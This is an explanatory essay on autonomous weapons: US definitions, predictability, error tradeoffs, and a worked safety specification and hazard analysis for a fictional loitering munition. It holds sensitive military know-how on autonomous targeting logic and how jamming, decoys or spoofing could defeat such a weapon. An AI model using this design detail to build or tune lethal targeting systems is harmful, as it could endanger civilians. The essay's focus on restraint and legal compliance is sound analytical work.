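# Autonomous weapons: specifying behaviour, verifying it, and choosing how they fail

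## What it means for an autonomous weapon to be predictable

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further action by the person who switched it on. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly for defence. Guns and missiles shoot down whatever flies at a ship or a base, and launchers on tanks intercept incoming rockets. Loitering munitions, a more mobile kind, are a cross between a missile and a drone. They circle over an area until their sensors detect a target, then dive onto it. In 2017 researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 154 weapons with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention, by the definition in the International Committee of the Red Cross study *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019).

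The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where. Somebody therefore has to work out beforehand what it will do in situations that nobody will be there to judge. The weapon's predictability is how well people can do this.

### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out definitions that have spread well beyond the Pentagon. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, needs no "further intervention by an operator" to select and engage targets. Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for engagement, and engaging means using force against them. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), this definition arguably covers the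 Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s.

Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are autonomous weapons designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Like other autonomous weapons, they select and engage targets without further input. One example is the Patriot air defence system in its automatic mode, which the crew watches and can halt if there is time.

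A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track candidates, time the shot or steer the last stretch of the flight by itself. In earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, for example, an operator flew the weapon and picked the target, and the guidance system could pursue that target even after the radio link dropped.

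Under the directive, whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how narrowly the operator must choose its targets. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a whole model of tank is too broad. Just Security describes a case where this rule is hard to apply. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search for the tanks one by one. If it does, the operator's choice is only weakly connected to the targets the drones eventually attack.

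The same aircraft can also change category without any change to its hardware, because the category depends on software settings and standing orders, which are easy to alter. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on every attack, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in practice.

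The American wording may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*), and the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended in September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text may want to check for a newer version.

### Reliable, predictable, understandable

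Engineers have traditionally judged weapons by their reliability, which is how often they do what they were designed to do under stated conditions. Testing and field experience give a fair estimate of it. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to a United Nations meeting, the ethicist Wendell Wallach (2016) argued that reliability is no longer enough for increasingly autonomous machines and that a separate concept of predictability is needed. He treated predictability as a matter of degree, in principle a probability, because only the laws of physics are absolutely predictable.

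An anti-personnel landmine can be highly reliable even though its outcomes are hard to predict. The directive excludes mines, but the Pentagon's law of war manual allows that they may count as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and the ICRC uses one as an example. A good mine is reliable because it goes off every time something above a certain weight presses on it. It is also predictable in what the ICRC calls the narrow sense, because everyone knows how it works. But it is hardly predictable in the broad sense, which concerns outcomes, because nobody can say who will step on it or in which year. A loitering weapon that attacks radars is similar. It may find and hit the right type of radar signal every time, but its user does not know which radar it will hit or whether civilians are nearby.

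For the reverse case, suppose a weapon attacks every vehicle with a hot engine inside a marked square kilometre. If an ambulance drives in, the weapon will hit it, as anyone who had read the manual could have predicted. The weapon is reliable and predictable, but nobody should use it on a road that ambulances use. Engineers would say it passes verification, the check that a system meets its written specification, but fails validation, the check that the specification and the system built to it meet the real need.

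*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability, pointing out that failure can be predictable too. A seeker (the sensor in a weapon's nose) that always fails in fog is unreliable in fog, but its user knows not to launch the weapon then.

Wallach's own definition slightly blurs the distinction between predictability and success, because it counts a weapon as predictable when the anticipated behaviour occurs and yields the intended result. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, ask only "what will an AI system do?", whether the outcome is right or wrong. Their version is more useful to anyone who must authorise an attack, because a commander who can foresee a bad result can decline to launch.

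Arthur Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides predictability differently, into technical and operational. Technical predictability, which is close to reliability, is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions in a real setting. A weapon may be technically predictable but operationally unpredictable, since people send autonomous weapons into places they do not fully know.

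Holland Michel pairs predictability with understandability, which is roughly how well people can grasp why a system does what it does. Neither guarantees the other. People can understand how a landmine works without being able to predict who its victim will be, and many drivers can predict what their brakes will do without understanding the hydraulics. But the two usually occur together. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, argues that users who don't understand a system well enough will lose predictability too. That seems right, particularly in unfamiliar situations, where past behaviour is a poor guide and users have to reason from how the system works.

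A weapon's predictability depends on who is making the prediction and on the surroundings, as Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) explain in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It is therefore not a fixed property that a manufacturer can state for the weapon. A trained crew may be able to foresee nearly everything a weapon does over open desert, while a hurried crew using the same weapon over a town may foresee very little.

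Sources disagree about how much importance to give predictability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that it should rank above performance because trust, liability, control and safety all depend on it. By contrast, the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argues that a focus on predictability "is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes" and that it is unclear what the word even requires. The ambulance example gives this objection some force, since a predictable weapon can still behave unacceptably, but predictability gives people the chance to reject that behaviour before anyone is hurt.

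### Two ways to be wrong

A weapon that selects targets can make two basic errors. It can attack something it should have spared (a false positive) or fail to attack something it should have attacked (a false negative).

Reducing one usually increases the other. For example, targeting software might score each vehicle from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembles a tank, and attack any that score above a set threshold. The table uses invented figures for 100 tanks and 100 tractors.

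| Threshold | Tanks attacked | Tanks missed | Tractors attacked | Tractors spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 95 | 5 | 8 | 92 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 1 | 99 |

Raising the threshold spares seven tractors but lets 25 more tanks through. Only a better sensor or better software can reduce both kinds of error at once. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error does, which varies with the job. A loitering munition that passes over a tank has perhaps wasted a flight, but if a ship's defences fail to engage one incoming missile, the ship may be lost.

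The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

Failure is the wider term. It means any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. Possible causes include coding errors, faulty controls, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Under the directive, then, if an enemy decoy fools the weapon or a situation arises that nobody thought of, that is a failure that the engineer has to plan for.

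Failures and unintended engagements overlap, but either can happen without the other. A weapon whose battery dies on the launcher has failed without engaging anyone. The radar-hunting munition might destroy a civilian radar that emits a matching signal, which would be an unintended engagement even if every component worked as designed.

The directive defines minimising failure as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission ...". This does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The definition is sensible, since a missile defence that never fires protects no one, but the directive gives no number for "acceptable", the hardest term to define.

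### Written rules and trained networks

How well people can predict a weapon's choices depends partly on how its software was made. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in service in 2019 ran on fairly simple, hand-written rules. For example, a rule might direct a radar-hunting munition to attack if a signal lies between two set frequencies, its pulses repeat at a set interval, and its source is inside the permitted area. An engineer can read each condition, consider what might satisfy it by accident, and test values just inside and just outside each limit.

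A neural network has no such list. It is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often millions. Developers give it labelled examples, such as pictures of tanks and tractors, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels, without anyone specifying what distinguishes a tank from a tractor. The rule the network ends up applying is spread across all those numbers, and it may depend on something irrelevant, such as mud that happened to surround the tanks in the training pictures.

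Neural networks are worth using because they can recognise things that no one knows how to describe in rules. Wallach accepted that machine learning can make a system more accurate at particular tasks while making its overall behaviour harder to predict. In the ICRC's terms, a rule-based weapon is unpredictable mainly in the broad sense, because its surroundings trigger it. A network adds unpredictability in the narrow sense, because its internal process is obscure. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists misclassifying targets under unfamiliar conditions among the dangers of newer AI-powered weapons.

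Once training has stopped, an ordinary image-recognition network will normally give the same answer to exactly the same picture, but no two pictures from a battlefield are exactly the same. Two other designs are less predictable. A system that goes on learning in the field can change its own behaviour after the tests are over, and Wallach called deploying one "foolhardy". Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, often produces outputs that depend partly on chance. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, considers it highly unsuitable for weapons, in part because of that uncontrolled variation.

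Wallach pointed out that developers often release even hand-written software with thousands of errors, known and unknown. Hand-written software still has the advantage that people can look for its errors.

### Why the law requires foresight

The law of armed conflict places duties on people before they attack. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and refrain from attacking if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The last duty requires the attacker to predict both the harm and the advantage. For a guided bomb, the attacker makes that prediction about a known target. For an autonomous weapon, the person who authorises its activation may be the last one able to make the prediction, and has to make it for every target the weapon might find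 while it is in the air.

The ICRC argues that commanders and operators will struggle to meet their legal obligations if they cannot foresee what activating an autonomous weapon will lead to. CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, noted that UNIDIR's researchers were already examining whether to approach such weapons in terms of how predictably they comply with these obligations.

Foresight also matters after an attack, when investigators ask whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated its effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to hold someone responsible for a technical fault that no one could have specifically anticipated. They add that everyone knows all autonomous systems eventually fail, and that this knowledge may itself be a reason to have anticipated some kind of harm. States have not settled whether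 to prohibit weapons that are too unpredictable to be judged this way.

Users can reliably make a weapon's effects easier to predict by limiting its task, its surroundings, the area it covers and how long it operates. Engineers call the stated range of conditions in which a weapon may be used its operating envelope, which covers place, time, weather, targets and enemy countermeasures. If the radar-hunting munition flies over open sea for 20 minutes, where good intelligence has located one enemy warship and no other source of the signal, its user can name the target before launch. The same munition with the same software could hit a radar its user didn't know about if it flew over a city for six hours.

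## Writing down what the weapon should do in each situation

An engineer can test a weapon only against a specification, a written account of what it should do. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous places such as radioactive sites, recommends defining each task by its expected inputs and outputs, its steps and the ways it could fail. The definition of the whole mission then adds the hazards of the place where the robot will work. The same approach suits a weapon, but the hazards also include an enemy trying to make it fail.

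### A fictional weapon

The Lapwing is a fictional loitering munition, and all its numbers are invented. An army uses it against one model of enemy vehicle, a truck that carries an air-defence radar. The commander marks a 4 km by 4 km box on the map, and the Lapwing searches it for up to 20 minutes.

The Lapwing carries a radio receiver that picks up radar signals and a camera with a neural network that recognises the truck. It finds its position by satellite, with a backup that tracks the munition's own movements. An operator can watch the camera picture and send commands as long as the radio link holds. Inside the box, however, the Lapwing can attack a truck without anyone's approval. Because the operator has chosen only a model of vehicle, the Lapwing would count as an autonomous weapon under the US directive.

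### The operating envelope

The first part of the specification is the Lapwing's operating envelope.

| Condition | Limit | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Inside the box, over open farmland with no town or village | Commander before launch, navigation in flight |
| Time | 20 minutes from entering the box | Onboard clock |
| Target | One model of radar truck | Receiver and camera |
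| Light and weather | Daylight, visibility of at least 3 km, wind below 12 metres per second, no snow on the ground | Crew before launch |
| Navigation | Position error of no more than 15 m | Navigation software |
| Enemy countermeasures | Jamming and simple decoy transmitters, but not full-size copies of the truck that also transmit | Intelligence staff before launch |

The right-hand column is easy to leave out, but a limit protects people only if something or someone checks it. The onboard clock tracks when the 20 minutes are over, but nothing on board will detect that the enemy brought in better decoys last week or that fog is forming at the far end of the box. For those conditions, the Lapwing depends on what people knew before launch.

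Performance may also fall before the weapon reaches the edge of its envelope. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest a warning when the system nears the edge, though they admit that the edge can be hard to detect. They also suggest a safety margin, which requires the system to work somewhat beyond the conditions its users expect. For example, the Lapwing's designers might require the camera to work at 2 km visibility but still forbid launches below 3 km. Larwood and colleagues say that how to check that an envelope is right is an open research question. They had air traffic control in mind, where no adversary uses decoys to deceive the system.

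### Operating states and the moves between them

The next part describes what the Lapwing can be doing at any moment. The Department of Defense defines an operating state simply as a variable, or set of variables, reflecting the system's status. The Lapwing has six:

- **Transit:** it flies to the box with the warhead off.
- **Searching:** it looks for trucks inside the box.
- **Tracking:** it circles a possible target and runs its checks.
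- **Asking:** it circles while it waits for the operator's answer.
- **Armed:** the warhead is live and the munition dives, which takes 12 seconds.
- **Aborted:** the warhead is off for good and the mission is over.

The transition table lists every permitted move between these states and what triggers it.

| From | To | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | Searching | The Lapwing enters the box |
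| Searching | Tracking | The receiver or the camera finds a possible target |
| Tracking | Searching | The target disappears, leaves the box or turns out not to be the truck |
| Tracking | Asking | The situation table below calls for the operator |
| Asking | Tracking | The operator approves the target |
| Asking | Searching | The operator refuses, or 30 seconds pass without an answer |
| Tracking | Armed | All five checks pass |
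| Armed | Tracking | A check fails more than 3 seconds before impact, so the Lapwing turns the warhead off and pulls up |
| Any state but Aborted | Aborted | Time runs out, the position error exceeds 15 m, the Lapwing leaves the box, a fault appears, the operator orders it, or a check fails in the last 3 seconds of a dive |

The five checks before arming are these:

1. The receiver and the camera agree that the target is the truck.
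2. The camera shows nobody outside the truck.
3. No other vehicle and no building stands within 50 m of it.
4. The truck and the Lapwing are both at least 50 m inside the edge of the box.
5. At least 15 seconds remain.

The operator can waive the first two checks but not the other three. In the last 3 seconds of a dive, the Lapwing is too low to pull up. It can still turn the warhead off, but it will hit the ground near the truck.

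This table permits 13 of the 30 possible moves between the six states. Much of the safety comes from leaving out the other 17. Because no move leads from Searching to Armed, the Lapwing cannot attack something it has not tracked. No move leads from Asking to Armed either, so the munition has to run its checks again after the operator says yes, in case a bus arrived while the operator was studying the picture. No move leads out of Aborted, so the munition cannot resume an attack after aborting it.

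The neural network supplies only part of the evidence for one of the five checks. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* recommends this kind of arrangement, in which a learned classifier never drives machinery directly but passes its output through a simpler "governor" that engineers can analyse.

Programmers can turn such a table into code almost line by line. *Mars Sample Recovery Helicopter Aerial Mode Commander Design Using Executable Models* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a developer reads the state diagram and may write an "if" statement for each condition for leaving a state.

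Tables also make it easier to find missing cases, where something happens that no row covers, and double cases, where the same inputs permit two different moves. *Analyzing Behavioural Scenarios over Tabular Specifications Using Model Checking* (2014) explains that a few simple constraints on how people fill in a table can rule out both. Heitmeyer, in *Software Cost Reduction*, traces the tabular method to David Parnas and the US Naval Research Laboratory, who began in the late 1970s by reconstructing the flight software of the Navy's A-7 aircraft.

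People are poor at spotting such mistakes by eye. *Modeling And Specifying Requirements for Safety Critical Systems* (2013) reports an automatic check of 4,319 logical expressions that defined an aircraft's mode changes. The check took between seconds and minutes, and found 57 places where the same inputs allowed two different changes. In one, the navigation system could have switched from inertial mode to either of two others. Such tools also found numerous errors, including a serious safety violation, in a contractor's requirements for a weapons control panel, which crews use to prepare weapons for launch. Those requirements had more than 250 variables. Users of the method need no advanced mathematical training, according to Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues in *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications* (1998).

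The Lapwing's table can also call for two different moves at once. Suppose people climb out of the truck just as it drives out of the box. The first event triggers a move to Asking and the second a move to Searching. The designers need a rule of precedence, and a sensible one is to make the most cautious move, ranking Aborted first, then Searching, Asking and Armed.

### Hard limits in English and in logic

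A hard limit is a rule the weapon must never break, whatever else goes wrong. The Lapwing's hard limits partly repeat the transition table, which describes how the designers mean the weapon to work. They should repeat it, because the limits must hold even if the table or its code contains a mistake.

Engineers often write such limits in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added symbols for time.

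| Plain English | Temporal logic |
|---|---|
| The warhead is never live outside the box. | `G (armed → in_box)` |
| Once the 20 minutes are over, the warhead is never live again. | `G (time_up → G ¬armed)` |
| If navigation fails, the Lapwing aborts within 2 seconds. | `G (nav_lost → F[0,2] aborted)` |

The words in lower case stand for statements that are true or false at any moment. G, for "globally", means "at this moment and every later one". The arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second", and ¬ means "not". F, for "finally", means "at some moment from now on", and the numbers after it limit that to the next 2 seconds. The first line means that, at every moment, if the warhead is live, the Lapwing is in the box.

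The second line needs both of its Gs because the inner one makes the ban on a live warhead permanent once `time_up` becomes true. With only the outer G, the formula would forbid a live warhead only while `time_up` is true. If a software fault then reset the clock, `time_up` would become false and the warhead could go live again.

The third line allows the Lapwing to explode if navigation fails one second before impact, because its 2 seconds have not run out. This is easy to miss in the English version. It is probably acceptable, since the backup system drifts very little in a second, but somebody has to decide whether it is.

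NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) translates requirements typed in a restricted form of English into logical formulas. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, describe the form: a scope (such as an operating mode), a condition, a component, the word "shall", a timing and a response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. The Lapwing's third limit would read "Upon nav_lost Lapwing shall within 2 seconds satisfy aborted". FRET's formula for such a rule is longer than the one above because it separately covers the case where the condition is already true at the first instant, such as when the Lapwing launches with broken navigation. Farrell and colleagues chose FRET because it is free, open-source and actively developed. The other requirements tools they list include Kapture, IBM's DOORS and Doorstop.

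Much of the benefit of the restricted form comes from the discussion it prompts. In one of Farrell and colleagues' projects, 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller grew to 42 once the engineers had discussed them and looked at the test cases. The project's industrial partner said that FRET "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement, according to *FRETting about Requirements* (2021).

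In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) put 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress through the same process. It took ten weeks, including about ten hours discussing vague wording with a specialist. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one rule and five ticks of the software clock in another. For detecting possible collisions with the user, a "high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The specialist based these numbers on experience from laboratory experiments. A threshold of 0.9 allows the robot to miss one possible collision in ten, which may well be too many, but because the requirement now states the number, anyone can see it and object.

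FRET can also check whether any design could obey all the rules at once. One rule required the dressing robot to confirm a command immediately if there was risk or ambiguity, but two others required it to combine several kinds of input first, and no robot could always do both. Other groups of rules failed at the first instant because nobody had written down the robot's starting condition. The check ignores probabilities, so it would not find a conflict between two recognition rates.

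Temporal logic cannot guarantee that its statements match the world. In the formula, `in_box` is true whenever the navigation software estimates that the Lapwing is in the box. Near the edge, an error of 15 m could mean the Lapwing is actually outside, which is why it arms only 50 m inside. If an enemy feeds it false satellite signals, the estimate could be wrong by kilometres while every formula still holds. Similarly, Chakraborty and colleagues point out that "immediately" in FRET means in the same step of the software's clock. It does not establish that a physical machine reacts without delay. Proving that the software obeys its limits is a separate task, and the proof will cover only what the formulas mention.

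### Ten situations and what to do in them

The transition table describes the weapon's behaviour in terms of the machine's states. Commanders and lawyers will find it easier to judge a list of situations, each with one of four responses. The weapon can engage (attack), hold (keep the warhead unarmed and continue watching or searching), ask (refer the decision to the operator) or abort (end the mission).

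| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| 1. The truck is transmitting in an empty field, and both sensors recognise it | Engage |
| 2. A bus stops 30 m from the truck | Hold until it leaves |
| 3. The bus arrives during the dive, 6 seconds before impact | Turn the warhead off, pull up and hold |
| 4. The crew are outside the truck and may be surrendering | Ask |
| 5. The receiver picks up the right signal, but the camera shows only a decoy transmitter on a stand | Hold |
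| 6. The sensors conflict: the camera shows the truck, but the receiver picks up no signal | Ask |
| 7. The truck drives out of the box | Hold |
| 8. The Lapwing finds the truck with 10 seconds left | Hold, then abort when time runs out |
| 9. Satellite navigation is lost and the position error passes 15 m | Abort |
| 10. Anything else | Ask |

The weapon responds differently to the bus and the crew because the bus is always off limits, while the crew leave the operator a decision to make. The law allows an army to attack soldiers at work but not soldiers who are surrendering, and people beside a radar truck may be either. An operator looking at the picture might be able to tell which.

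The Lapwing's response to lost navigation is similar to one specified for aircraft software. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) includes sample requirements for a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. The system must check that its inputs are plausible and, when they are not, switch to a reduced mode and alert the pilot. The Lapwing has no pilot on board to take over, so it aborts instead.

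Situations 7 and 8 apply the main rule of behaviour in the US directive. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended, and within other relevant limits, such as environmental ones. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from the operator "before continuing the engagement". The directive leaves that choice to the designer. It does not specify how long the weapon should wait for an answer or what it should do if none comes, although "before continuing" implies that it may not continue without one.

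*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes rules that can give a duty a deadline, marked "within", and a fallback for when the deadline passes, marked "otherwise". The Lapwing's rule would be "ask the operator, get an answer within 30 seconds, otherwise hold". With that fallback, jamming the radio cannot turn a doubtful case into an attack. But an enemy can still use jamming to make the Lapwing hold in every doubtful case, and the army has to accept that loss.

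Exceptions also need careful wording. Someone might write "attack the truck unless people are outside it, unless the operator approves". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) warns that chains of "unless" can have more than one logical meaning, and recommends if-then-else instead. The rule then becomes "if another vehicle or a building is within 50 m, hold; else, if people are outside the truck and the operator has not approved, ask; else, go on to the remaining checks". This makes clear that the operator's approval does not override the hold for a nearby bus.

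*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a paper on a tool for checking such rules, defines two weaknesses to look for once the table is complete. A set of rules is too restrictive if the machine cannot do its job while obeying them all. The Lapwing's rules might be too restrictive if radar crews nearly always work outside their trucks, because almost every attack would then need an operator and a working radio link. A set of rules is insufficient if the machine can obey them all and still do something unacceptable. For example, if a farm worker is resting under a tree 20 m from the truck, hidden from the camera, all five checks pass and the Lapwing attacks. Adding a row to the table would not help, because the weapon cannot respond to a person it has not detected. Only careful choice of where and when to use the weapon can make such a case less likely.

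Situation 10, "anything else", has a related weakness. It covers combinations of sensor readings that nobody listed, but not cases where the network mistakes something new for something familiar. For example, if the network labelled an unusual crane in the camera image as the radar truck, and there was a stray signal of the right kind nearby, the weapon would treat this as situation 1.

### How well it must recognise the truck

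Every row that mentions the truck depends on the Lapwing being able to recognise one. The specification has to state how reliably it must do so, and a single average is not enough. Suppose testers show the camera 1,000 pictures, 900 taken in clear air and 100 in haze. It gets 98% of the clear pictures right and 60% of the hazy ones, which makes 942 correct answers, or 94.2%. The camera would meet a requirement of "at least 94%" even though it fails on two hazy pictures in five, so the average would be of almost no use to an army deploying the Lapwing in a hazy valley.

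Larwood and colleagues recommend breaking accuracy down by type of object and comparing results on the developers' data with results on data from the place of use. A specification for the Lapwing might set these requirements.

| Condition | Radar trucks recognised, at least | Civilian vehicles mistaken for one, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, high sun | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Haze, 3 to 5 km visibility | 85% | 1 in 1,000 |
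| Low sun, long shadows | 85% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Truck partly under netting | 70% | 1 in 1,000 |

The figures in the middle column fall as conditions get harder, because missing a truck usually means a wasted flight. The figure in the last column stays the same, because hitting a bus by mistake is just as bad in haze. To stay within that limit, the camera will have to reject more real trucks when the picture is poor. The last column should also be split by vehicle type, since a camera that never mistakes a car for the truck could still confuse it with a fire engine, whose ladder looks a little like a folded antenna. The hazard analysis has to give the reasons for the figure in the last column.

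A recognition requirement should also cover stability. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that turns green above 50% and red below it, so that tiny changes around 50% make it flicker. If the Lapwing attacked at any score above 0.9, a truck whose score varied between 0.89 and 0.91 could make it repeatedly dive and pull up. The usual solution, called hysteresis, is to set two thresholds. The Lapwing might start a dive only after 3 seconds above 0.9 and break it off only below 0.8. The drawback is that it may finish an attack at a score too low to start one.

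### Words that resist definition

The specification so far does not define "civilian", "surrendering" or "excessive", the most important words in the law of armed conflict. Critics argue that nobody can define them well enough for a machine. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) treats the legal rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as matters of qualitative judgement. Whether someone is a "civilian" depends partly on what they are doing and why. Surrender is an act of communication, such as raising hands, showing a white cloth or dropping a rifle. Deciding whether expected deaths are "excessive" means comparing them with military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

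Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience that more data will not give software the judgement that soldiers use. A child crouching by a road in a war zone could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers decide which by reading intent and context, while software compares patterns of pixels. In 2009 Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan and authorised fire when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion. The conclusion was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Experienced people misjudged despite good information, so the incident is better evidence that judgement is hard than that people are good at it.

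One reply is that a narrow task leaves less to define. The Lapwing needs no definition of "civilian" because it looks for one model of military truck and keeps away from all other vehicles and buildings. The commander judges before launch whether harm would be excessive, for one kind of target in one stretch of farmland over 20 minutes, so the software doesn't have to. Ramos accepts part of this argument and says autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to cause errors.

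Farmland is more cluttered than any of those. The reply works best there for the term "civilian objects", since few civilian vehicles carry a large military radar.

A commander's judgement before launch that the expected harm would not be excessive holds only while the information behind it is current. A bus travelling at 40 km an hour crosses the whole box in six minutes, so one that was well outside at launch can be beside the truck long before the 20 minutes are over. The 50 m check is meant to catch this, but distance is a crude substitute for a judgement about harm. The Lapwing would hold its attack for an abandoned tractor within 50 m, but could attack with a full school bus 60 m away. The military advantage can change too. If a ceasefire begins in the twelfth minute, destroying the radar may gain nothing, and only an abort order over a working radio link would stop the attack. Limiting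 the flight to 20 minutes leaves less time for such changes but doesn't rule them out.

The reply is weakest for surrender. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) gives a useful test. A machine needs the capabilities that its rules' triggers require, and if designers cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities, a compliant machine is not feasible. "If the crew surrender, do not attack" fails this test because the Lapwing cannot recognise surrender. The specification substitutes people outside the truck, which the camera can detect. This protects a crew who climb out and stand in the open, but not a crew who wave a white shirt from the cab window, because all five checks can still pass. The enemy can also easily exploit the substitute by keeping somebody standing beside every radar to prevent an attack.

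Narrowing the target type stops helping once the targets are people. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, where government forces used Kargu-2 drones against supply convoys and retreating fighters. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drones were acting autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. Retreating fighters are generally lawful targets, but surrendering fighters are not, and the two can look much alike from the air. A weapon sent against "enemy fighters" would have to distinguish between them for every person it found, even if its search area were only 100 metres by 100 metres.

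## Finding the hazards and setting a tolerable failure rate

A hazard is any condition that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage. Hazard analysis is the search for situations the specification's writers didn't think of and for ways the weapon's safeguards could fail.

### Starting from broken parts

The US military developed failure modes and effects analysis in the late 1940s. Engineers go through a weapon's parts one by one, list the ways each could fail, and work out what each failure would do to the whole weapon. A few rows of the analysis for the Lapwing might look like this.

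| Part | Failure | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard clock | Runs 10% slow | The Lapwing can attack about 2 minutes after its time is up | Add a second clock, and abort if the two disagree |
| Radio | Goes dead | The operator cannot answer questions or order an abort | Hold in doubtful cases |
| Warhead switch | Sticks in the live position | The warhead is live outside the box | Put a second switch in the same circuit |
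| Camera lens | Mists over | The picture blurs | Check the picture's sharpness before arming |

The misted lens can be more dangerous than a fully blocked one. A black picture would stop the attack, because the camera could not recognise the truck. A slightly blurred picture might still show a large truck but not a person standing next to it. The checks for people and other vehicles pass when the camera shows none, so a poor picture makes them more likely to pass.

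This kind of analysis suits hardware, because a manufacturer can test a thousand switches, count the failures and enter the failure rate in the table. But engineers usually consider one failure at a time, and the table omits harm that occurs when nothing has broken.

### Harm with every part working

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the harm and works back. It treats accidents as failures of control and has four steps:

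1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls what. For the Lapwing, orders pass from the commander to the operator, the software and the warhead, and information comes back up.
3. For each command, ask when it would be harmful to leave it out, to give it at all, to give it too early or too late, or to let it last too long or stop too soon.
4. Work out how each harmful case could come about, including through wrong or outdated information.

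Asking whether the operator's approval could last too long exposes a gap in the Lapwing's specification. Suppose an operator sees soldiers working beside a truck and approves the attack, which waives the check for people. The truck disappears behind some trees before the Lapwing can dive, so the munition goes back to searching. Four minutes later it finds a radar truck, and the people beside this one have their hands up. Nothing in the specification ends the waiver when the Lapwing loses the target. If the programmers let the waiver persist, the munition will attack people who are surrendering, even though the camera, the radio, the operator and the software have worked as intended. The designers need a rule that approval lapses whenever the Lapwing returns to searching, and in any case after 20 seconds.

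Asking the same questions would also reveal the risk of attacking a radar truck that friendly troops have captured and are driving home. The truck passes all five checks, so only the commander's knowledge of where those troops are can protect them.

STPA shows which commands could do harm even when every switch works, but it produces no failure rates and finds only the hazards the team thinks of. A project can sensibly use it alongside the other method, which gives the odds that a switch sticks.

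### When a person and a machine share a decision

Larwood and colleagues focus on the points where information passes between a person and an AI system, such as the Lapwing's request for approval. They start with a diagram that has one lane for each person or system. Each lane contains a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a model of decision-making popular with armed forces. The analyst marks every place where information crosses between lanes, applies a general list of failures to each crossing, and adapts the list to the case. The analyst then traces causes backwards and effects forwards through the diagram.

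The general list covers whether a person uses the machine's output as the designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or ignores it. It also covers problems with the output's accuracy, bias, variability, stability, handling of uncertainty, and robustness near the edge of the operating envelope. Some of these failures are easy to overlook. For example, software that accumulates evidence may count every camera frame as new evidence, so thirty nearly identical frames of a crane could raise its confidence that it has found a radar truck, even though every frame contains the same mistake.

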